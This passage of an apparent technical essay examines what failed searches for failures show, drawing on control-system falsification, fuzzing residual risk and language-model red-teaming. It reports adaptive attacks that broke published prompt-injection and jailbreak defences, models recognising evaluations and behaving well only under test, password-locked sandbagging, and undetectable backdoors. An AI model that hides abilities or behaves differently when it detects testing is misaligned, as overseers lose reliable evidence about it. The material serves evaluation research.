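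Planting failures carelessly can also distort the results. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) rechecked 19 models with planted quirks. The better a model had kept its general knowledge, the more clearly one tool for reading internal activity revealed its quirk (correlation 0.76). Damage from the planting may therefore have hidden some quirks from this tool. In other models, training on documents left obvious traces that made the planted behaviour easier to find. The recovery rate for planted failures could therefore be higher or lower than the rate for natural ones.

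### Null results that did not last

Nasr and colleagues re-examined 12 published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop users from obtaining harmful answers, and others to stop planted text from hijacking an agent. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after trying a fixed list of known attacks or running a generic search with little compute.

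The researchers adapted their search to each defence and gave it far more computing power. Two defences that change the prompt had let through as few as 1 percent of the standard attacks, but the adapted search beat both more than 95 percent of the time. For MetaSecAlign, which trains the model to resist attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2 to 96 percent. Most of the other defences also failed more than 90 percent of the time.

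Information about how a defence works helped the search. MELON runs the agent a second time with a different instruction and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. The search succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about this check and 95 percent of the time with the details. Some filters also returned a confidence score, which gave the search a graded measure of progress instead of only a yes or no.

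Even these searches missed failures. Nasr and colleagues held a competition with more than 500 participants and compared the results with automated search on a selected set of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69 percent of the scenarios, while the participants together succeeded in all of them, so the search missed attacks that existed in the other 31 percent. It is hard for one algorithm to match hundreds of people, but a widely used agent may face at least that many attackers.

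These results don't mean that every null result in red-teaming is wrong. Nasr and colleagues chose which defences to attack, and they set out to learn whether each could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Much of the evidence they overturned was also already weak, because it came from running a fixed list of old attacks, which involves very little searching.

Agents that browse the web are now being tested in similar ways. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) refines its attacks separately for each defence, using feedback from up to ten rounds of queries. It cites an earlier study that tested eight defences against instructions planted in an agent's data and bypassed all of them. Ten rounds is still a small search compared with GCG, which by default makes about 256,000 queries to optimise a single 20-token string.

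### When the model recognises the test

A PID controller computes the same command from the same readings, whether they come from a simulator or a real steam condenser, but a language model may detect that an inbox looks artificial or that a request resembles a known safety test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) cites earlier work in which leading models could detect that they were being evaluated and behaved differently. The behavior that the tester searches may then differ from the behavior that users will encounter.

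Suppose an agent fails in one of every 1,000 ordinary runs, but recognises 90 percent of tests and behaves well in all of those. Its failure rate under test is then one in 10,000. The chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 tests is 74 percent, compared with about 5 percent if the agent could not recognise tests. If it recognised every test, no number of tests would reveal a failure.

A guided search might make agents more likely to recognise that they are being tested. Each rewrite in a system such as SIRAJ can add urgency or unusual detail, which may make the test look less like real use. SIRAJ's simulated environments are also simpler than real websites and file systems. Agents may recognise later rewrites more easily than early ones, but testing this would require measuring recognition at each round.

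Taylor and colleagues studied sandbagging, in which a model hides its abilities during an evaluation. Their red team trained two models to perform worse unless the prompt contained a password, and three others to perform normally but with distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A blue team then tried to identify the sandbagging models.

After 160 person-hours, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagging model and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, slightly fewer than the average from coin tosses. Searching over prompts helped little because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model, so their mistakes looked natural.

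Changing the model worked better than changing the prompt. Training each model on a single correct answer from the evaluation restored both sandbagging models to full performance. It also improved some of the models that were not sandbagging, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it.

This remedy may not work for a model that hides misbehaviour. Showing the model a correct answer can draw out a hidden ability without teaching it much, but showing it an example of misbehaviour might create the fault the tester was looking for. The red team also deliberately trained the models to sandbag, and Taylor and colleagues caution that sandbagging that arises on its own could be easier or harder to detect.

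### What carries over from controllers

Some findings about controllers have now been repeated directly in language models, while others are only useful comparisons.

| Finding from control systems | Counterpart in language models | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| A different search can overturn a null result | Tuned GCG, adaptive attacks on published defences | Directly |
| Training against one search leaves failures it could not reach | Defences trained on known attacks failed against new ones | Directly |
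| Yes-or-no results create plateaus | Every refusal scores the same, but transcripts still give guidance | Partly |
| Random walks can measure ruggedness | The result would depend heavily on the rewriting model | By analogy |
| Small differences between runs can grow over time | One early word or tool call can change the rest of a run | By analogy |

The last row is only an analogy because the Lyapunov exponent is defined for runs that can start arbitrarily close together. Two different prompts differ by at least one token, and two runs of the same prompt can diverge by chance.

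Nobody has written a set of rules that can do the range of work a language-model agent does, so there is no equivalent hand-designed controller to compare it with. Evidence from language models shows that searches against neural networks often miss failures, but it can't show that they miss more than they would in a comparable hand-written system.

Failure rates are also harder to interpret for AI agents. A controller's test inputs usually have fixed ranges, so a failure rate of one in 10,000 has a clear meaning once the tester has chosen how to sample them. Testers have no agreed way to sample everything that users, websites and attackers might write. The same agent could fail on one in a million ordinary requests and on half the requests that a skilled attacker writes.

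## What can be concluded from finding nothing

When many random tests all pass, a tester can put an upper limit on how often the system fails, but can't conclude that no failure exists. To judge the chance that one does, the tester also needs to know how likely the search was to find a failure if there was one.

### After N clean tests

If a system fails on a share p of inputs, N independent random tests all pass with probability (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives

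p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 clean simulations, a tester can be 95 percent confident that the system fails on less than 1 percent of inputs. After 1,500, the limit is 0.2 percent. The "95 percent" means that a system with a higher failure rate would have passed all the tests less than 5 percent of the time.

The same formula applies to whole searches. If one method finds nothing in 30 runs on a controller, as often happened in Song and colleagues' benchmark, the chance that another run would find a failure is probably below 9.5 percent. After ten runs that find nothing, ten being the usual number in ARCH-COMP, the limit is 26 percent. These limits apply to the chance that a run of that method finds a failure, not to the share of inputs that fail.

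The limit also applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. Shi and colleagues' four-legged robot survived 1,000 standard push tests, which suggests that such pushes knock it over less than 0.3 percent of the time. That estimate may well be right for standard pushes, but it doesn't cover a learned adversary, which made the robot fall every time.

A tester can allow for a known difference between testing and real use. If N tests find no failures, and no input is more than k times as common in real use as in the tests, the upper limit on the real failure rate is 3k/N. With 1,500 tests and k = 20, that is 4 percent. An attacker who can choose a failing input every time makes k so large that the limit is useless.

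### How much a null result should change one's mind

Bayes' rule combines the search's detection power with how likely a failure seemed beforehand. If the prior probability of a failure is q and the search has detection power d, the probability that a failure exists after a null result is

q(1 − d) / (q(1 − d) + 1 − q)

This assumes that the search never reports a failure in a system that has none, which is reasonable if someone checks every reported failure. With a prior of 30 percent, the results are:

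| Detection power | Probability of a failure after a null result |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30% |
| 20% | 26% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |
| 99% | 0.4% |

A search with 20 percent power has hardly told the tester anything, however many simulations it used.

The prior can be estimated from results on similar systems. Song and colleagues' searches found failures in 11 of 23 neural policies, which suggests a prior of about 48 percent for another network of that kind. A null result would lower this to 8 percent if the search had 90 percent power, but only to 42 percent if it had 20 percent power. The prior may be too low, since it counts only the failures that those searches found.

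Running several searches helps if they miss different failures. Five independent searches with 20 percent power each have a combined power of 67 percent, so if they all find nothing, a 30 percent prior probability that a failure exists drops to 12 percent. If all five can find only the same fifth of failures, the probability drops only to 26 percent, the same as after one search. The steam condenser looks more like the second case, because five guided tools failed on it in 2025 while FReaK succeeded in every run.

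Power also depends on the kind of failure. With 1,500 random tests, power is 78 percent if the failure region fills a thousandth of the input space, but only 14 percent if it fills a ten-thousandth. A figure for detection power therefore means little unless the tester says what kind of failure it refers to.

### Estimating power with planted failures

The most direct way to estimate a search's detection power is to plant failures and count how many it finds. Software engineers do this with mutation analysis, in which they make many copies of a program, put a small fault in each, and see which faults their tests catch. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) argues that the method gives the best estimate of the defects left after testing.

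The argument depends on the coupling effect hypothesis, that tests able to catch small faults will also catch the larger ones that real programmers make. Even with this assumption, the paper treats the number of uncaught faults as an ordinal measure, which can rank two programs by how many defects probably remain but can't give the number. The paper also notes that fuzzers usually rely on crashes to detect errors. A fault that produces a wrong answer without crashing can go undetected even if the fuzzer runs the faulty code.

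A tester could retrain copies of a neural policy so that each fails in a small, known region. If the search finds 18 of 20 such failures, its estimated power is 90 percent, but with so few trials the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 68 to 99 percent. If the probability that the original policy has a failure was 30 percent before the search, it could be anywhere from under 1 percent to 12 percent after the search finds nothing.

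A larger error arises if real failures are harder to find than planted ones. If the search finds 90 percent of the planted failures but would find only 20 percent of real ones, the tester will report a 4 percent chance of a remaining failure when the correct figure is 26 percent. Testers have reason to expect such a gap, because they can plant only failures they have thought of, and training has already removed many of the real failures that were easy to find. In AuditBench, changing how researchers planted a behaviour lowered the auditor's success rate from 51 to 22 percent.

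Planting failures of several sizes would let the tester report how the recovery rate falls as the failures get smaller. The tester could also run the search on older versions of the system whose natural failures are already known. Those failures are more realistic than planted ones, although the KataGo experiments suggest that a new version may have different failures.

### Why guided search breaks the simple limit

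The 3/N rule applies only to independent random tests, and the tests in a guided search are not independent. Imagine a system with one input between 0 and 1 that fails whenever the input is above 0.9. Its robustness score also dips near 0.1 but stays positive there. A search that starts at 0.2 moves into the dip and spends all 1,500 simulations there. The rule would put the failure rate below 0.2 percent, but the true rate is 10 percent.

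The rule can also be too pessimistic. On the landscape where the score is the number of ones, 1,500 guided tests would almost certainly find a failure that fills a millionth of the space, so finding nothing there would be much stronger evidence than 3/N implies.

Testers can keep a valid upper limit on the failure rate p by mixing in random tests. If each test has a 50 percent chance of being a fresh random draw, it has at least a p/2 chance of finding a failure, whatever the guided tests do. The limit after N tests without a failure is then 6/N. The random tests use half the budget, but the guided half can still find failures that random testing would miss.

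### Residual risk in fuzzing

Fuzzing researchers have worked on this problem for longer. They define residual risk as the chance that more testing would expose an error after a campaign that found none. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats testing like an ecologist's survey of species. If many species in a sample appear only once, there are probably more that the ecologist hasn't seen.

The Good-Turing estimator turns this into a number. If n₁ species appeared exactly once in N observations, the chance that the next observation is a new species is about

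n₁ / N

In fuzzing, a species can be a path through the program's code. If a fuzzer has run a million tests and 40 paths occurred only once, the chance that the next test takes a new path is about 40 in a million. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* applies the estimator to campaigns that found no vulnerabilities. If an undiscovered error would show up as a new path, the next test is no more likely to trigger the error than to take a new path.

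For independent tests, 3/N gives a tighter limit in this example, 3 in a million. But n₁/N also shows whether testing is still turning up new behaviour, and the method can predict how much the risk would fall with more tests. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) limits the estimate to attackers whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. Most of the adaptive attacks that broke published language-model defences used far more computing power than the original tests, so the estimate would not cover them.

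To use the estimator on an AI agent, a tester has to decide what counts as a species. One choice is the sequence of tools that the agent would call. SIRAJ's batches of 30 tests contained 28.4 different sequences on average, so an average of at least 26.8 must have occurred only once. The formula then gives a chance of nearly 90 percent that the next test would produce a new sequence. This estimate is rough, because SIRAJ's test writer is instructed to avoid repeats, but 30 tests clearly did not come close to covering all the possible sequences.

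Guided fuzzers bring back the problem of dependent tests, because they keep inputs that reach new code and modify them to create later tests. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) calls the resulting estimation error adaptive bias. The chance of finding a particular bug rises during the campaign as the fuzzer collects inputs closer to triggering it. An estimate based on the whole campaign includes early tests that had little chance of finding the bug, so it can understate the current risk.

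Böhme and colleagues estimate the chance that the next test reaches new code and use it as an upper limit on the residual risk. They developed two classes of estimators that correct for adaptive bias. One test can also reach several new pieces of code at once. The ordinary estimator counts each piece, so it overstates the chance of finding anything new. Lee and Böhme account for these dependencies in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*.

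A simpler rule is to stop when discoveries become rare. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of stopping when the search finds fewer than ten new branches every 15 minutes. This can save computing time, but a search also stops making discoveries when it gets stuck.

### Modelling the score with Part-X

Part-X, the tool that divides the input space into regions, was designed to say something useful after a null result. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021), in *Part-X*, point out that most falsification tools can't say whether a system is even likely to be safe when the budget runs out. Their method works as follows:

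1. Treat the whole input space as one region and simulate a small sample of inputs from it.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the scores. This statistical model predicts the score of every untested input and gives the uncertainty of each prediction.
3. Use Bayesian optimisation to choose more inputs that may have low scores, and update the model.
4. Estimate the lowest and highest plausible scores in the region. If even the lowest is above zero, label the region safe. If even the highest is below zero, label it failing.
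5. If neither is true, cut the region in two and repeat, until the budget runs out or the regions become too small to cut.

Part-X then estimates the failure volume, the share of the input space where a chosen quantile of the predicted score is below zero. With a cautious quantile, this share includes inputs where a violation is only plausible.

Pedrielli and colleagues tested Part-X on a simulated fighter aircraft that has to avoid hitting the ground for 15 seconds. The tester could vary the aircraft's initial roll, pitch and yaw. They ran Part-X 50 times from each starting altitude, with up to 5,000 simulations per run, and compared the results with those from the same number of random tests.

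| Starting altitude (feet) | Part-X runs that found a crash | Random-testing runs that found a crash | Part-X's upper limit on the failure volume, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,300 | 50 | 50 | 702 |
| 2,338 | 35 | 15 | 12 |
| 2,338.4 | 4 | 0 | 9.3 |
| 2,338.5 | 0 | 0 | 8.8 |
| 2,350 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 0 | Left blank |

When the aircraft starts a tenth of a foot above 2,338.4 feet, Part-X no longer finds any crashes, but its upper limit hardly changes, which is how a good method should behave.

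The 3/N rule gives an upper limit of 12 crashes per million tests at each altitude where none of the 250,000 random tests crashed. Part-X's limit is only slightly lower at 2,338.5 feet. At 2,350 feet, it is about 250 times lower, because the aircraft cleared the ground by at least 11.6 feet in every run and Part-X's model uses this margin to calculate the limit.

That extra confidence is justified only if the score is smooth within each region and the first sample produces a model that predicts held-out scores well. A narrow failure that doesn't affect the scores around it can break both conditions. The method also assumes that the same input always gives the same run, which isn't true of most language-model agents.

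The journal version, *Part-X* (2023), says the method computes the probability that undiscovered violations exist and provides formal guarantees, but the method's results in ARCH-COMP suggest more caution.

### An upper limit of zero on a system that fails

AT52, one of ARCH-COMP's gear requirements for the automatic transmission, applies to second gear. Khandait and colleagues report that Part-X found a violation in all ten runs with the fixed input format, after an average of 66.5 simulations, and that the competition's checker confirmed all ten. Yet their table lists both the lower and upper 95 percent limits on the failure volume as zero.

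Random testing also found a violation of the requirement in all ten runs, after 74.1 simulations on average. This implies that about 1.3 percent of inputs violate it, or between 0.6 and 2.3 percent after allowing for chance. Rounding doesn't explain the zero either, because the table prints other limits as small as 0.000027.

The next table compares Part-X's limits with the failure rates implied by random testing, all for the fixed input format.

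| Requirement | Part-X runs with a violation, of 10 | Failure rate implied by random testing | Part-X's limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission: stay in first gear after shifting | 10 | 4.9% | 22–59% |
| Transmission: stay in second gear after shifting | 10 | 1.3% | 0–0% |
| Transmission: keep engine speed below 4,750 rpm | 10 | 5.3% | 12–28% |
| Five cars: all keep their distance | 10 | 0.07% | 0–0% |
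| Five cars: the last two keep returning to a safe gap | 0 | None found | 0–0% |

Some of the upper limits are several times too high, which is safer than being too low and is what a cautious quantile would produce. The dangerous errors are the upper limits of zero. The table has nine of these across both input formats, and at least one tool found a violation for each of those nine problems in the 2025 or 2026 competition. One of the nine is the steam condenser with free-format inputs. Its upper limit with fixed-format inputs is above zero, although no tool is known to have found a violation in that format.

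These figures are also older than they appear, since the same limits, including the zeros for second gear, are in the competition's 2022 report, *ARCH-COMP 2022* (Ernst, Arcaini and colleagues, 2022). Both editions state that they do not analyse the Part-X results in depth. The column for the share of running time is labelled "non-simulation" in the 2022 edition and "simulation" in the later one, but the numbers are the same.

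Nobody seems to have published an explanation for the zeros, but the smooth model and the random sampling used to measure the volume could produce them together. The score for a gear requirement tends to stay at a few fixed values and then drop suddenly. A throttle and a brake signal that can each change every five seconds give roughly 14 numbers to search over, and 2,000 simulations cover that space very thinly. The model may therefore treat each violation as an isolated dip with almost no width, so the random points all miss it.

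The second step is to calculate the confidence limit, which Pedrielli and colleagues do from the differences between repeated runs. If every run estimates a volume of zero, the average and the spread are both zero, so the upper limit is zero too. The interval measures how much the estimates vary between runs, and ten runs with the same faulty model will all give the same estimate. The 2021 paper leaves the limits blank when every estimate is zero, which is better than reporting a limit of zero.

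The random tests would have given a more defensible answer for the last requirement in the table. They found no violation in ten runs of up to 1,500 simulations, so the 3/N rule gives an upper limit of 0.02 percent on the violation rate. That limit is consistent with the violations other tools later found.

### Predicting rare failures from near misses

Testers can also use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. Hydrologists use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) applies it to fuzzing that compares a program's resource use on different inputs, and uses the observed differences to estimate the largest one that could occur.

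*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones et al., 2025) applies a similar idea to language models. It estimates the probability that each test prompt makes the model produce a particular harmful behaviour. This gives much more information than a pass or fail, because a prompt that triggers the behaviour once in 10,000 attempts counts as closer to failure than one that triggers it once in a million.

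They then look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Extreme value theory suggests that the quantity −ln(−ln p) rises by a roughly constant amount each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. This is the same as multiplying the exponent of p by a constant factor. Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk to two-thirds of its size, and if that continues:

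| Number of prompts | Highest probability of the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 |
| 1,000 | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 |
| 100,000 | 0.02 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.07 |

A tester who ran each of the first 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly see no failures. But a million users' prompts are forecast to include at least one that would produce the behaviour in about 7 percent of runs.

Jones and colleagues found that such forecasts could predict when harmful behaviours would emerge with up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had tested. The earlier method they describe as closest to theirs could forecast only particular single-token outputs on synthetic prompts.

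The method assumes that the test prompts resemble the ones users will send and that the trend seen in testing continues beyond the data. It should work well for failures that become gradually more likely across prompts. It would miss a failure triggered only by a secret password, because results from prompts without the password can't be used to predict what happens when it is present.

Extrapolating from robustness scores has a similar weakness. On the steam condenser, a tester could use the lowest scores from random testing to estimate how often a score would fall below zero. But the estimate would cover only steam signals that the random tests could generate, so it would miss any violations that require other signals.

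### Failures that no efficient search can find

There are also failures that no practical search has a useful chance of finding. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) showed in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* how a dishonest developer could create them by planting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model behave as the attacker wants.

The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that is easy to check but practically impossible to forge without a secret key. The developer adds a hidden check to an ordinary model. If part of the input contains a valid signature, the model gives the attacker's chosen output. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before.

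Someone who can only run the model gets no guidance in searching for a valid signature, because every invalid one leaves the output unchanged, as in the landscape with a single rewarded string. Forging a signature at a common security level takes about 10³⁸ steps, or about 10²² years at a billion steps per second.

The result assumes that nobody can forge such signatures efficiently, which cryptographers widely believe but nobody has proved. The first construction also hides the backdoor only from people who can't inspect the model. Someone with the weights might notice the part that checks signatures, as an engineer reading a hand-designed controller's code probably would.

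A second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. The attacker follows the prescribed training algorithm and tampers only with its random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that this hides the backdoor only for particular methods that learn from randomly generated features, not for the way developers train large language models. Attackers more often plant backdoors by corrupting the training data, and those need not be as hard to find as a signature is to forge. The title of a recent reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), makes this distinction.

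This rules out a search that can find every possible failure in every model, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training creates undetectable failures by accident. A tester who can't exclude a dishonest developer needs evidence about who trained the model and how, which no number of clean tests can replace.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2025) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it, if the task the model is meant to perform has a suitable mathematical structure.

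### What a report of a null result should state

*Assurances in Software Testing* proposes that security certificates give statistical guarantees and state the conditions under which those guarantees hold. A report that a search found no failures needs similar detail, because the search may have been thorough or may have had little chance of finding any.

| What to state | What it tells the reader |
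|---|---|
| Search space: what the tester could vary, the allowed ranges and the input format. For an agent, also which text and tools the tester controlled | Which failures the search could not have reached |
| Budget: tests per run, number of runs and any time limit | Whether a longer search might succeed |
| Score history: the lowest score over time, and how often the score stayed the same | Whether the search was still making progress, had got stuck or had no guidance |
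| Random baseline: the number of random tests, their distribution and their lowest score | A valid limit on the failure rate, and whether guidance helped |
| Planted failures: how many, what kinds and how many the search found | An estimate of detection power |

Published results often leave out most of this. ARCH-COMP's main tables, for example, give the number of successful runs and how many simulations those runs needed. They don't give the lowest score in the runs that failed, so a reader can't tell how close those runs came to succeeding. Publishing every tested input and its score would solve this and let other researchers look for plateaus or check the random baseline.

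The first searches on the steam condenser show why the last row of the table matters. Simulated annealing and random simulation both missed existing violations, even though the other rows would have looked reassuring. The score was giving simulated annealing some guidance, and the roughly 30,000 random simulations put an upper bound of about one in 10,000 on the failure rate.

A planted failure might have exposed the problem in advance, but only if it resembled the real one. If the real violations needed a steam flow that changed at almost every moment, planting a failure that could be triggered by a simple step change in the flow would have made the search look better than it was.
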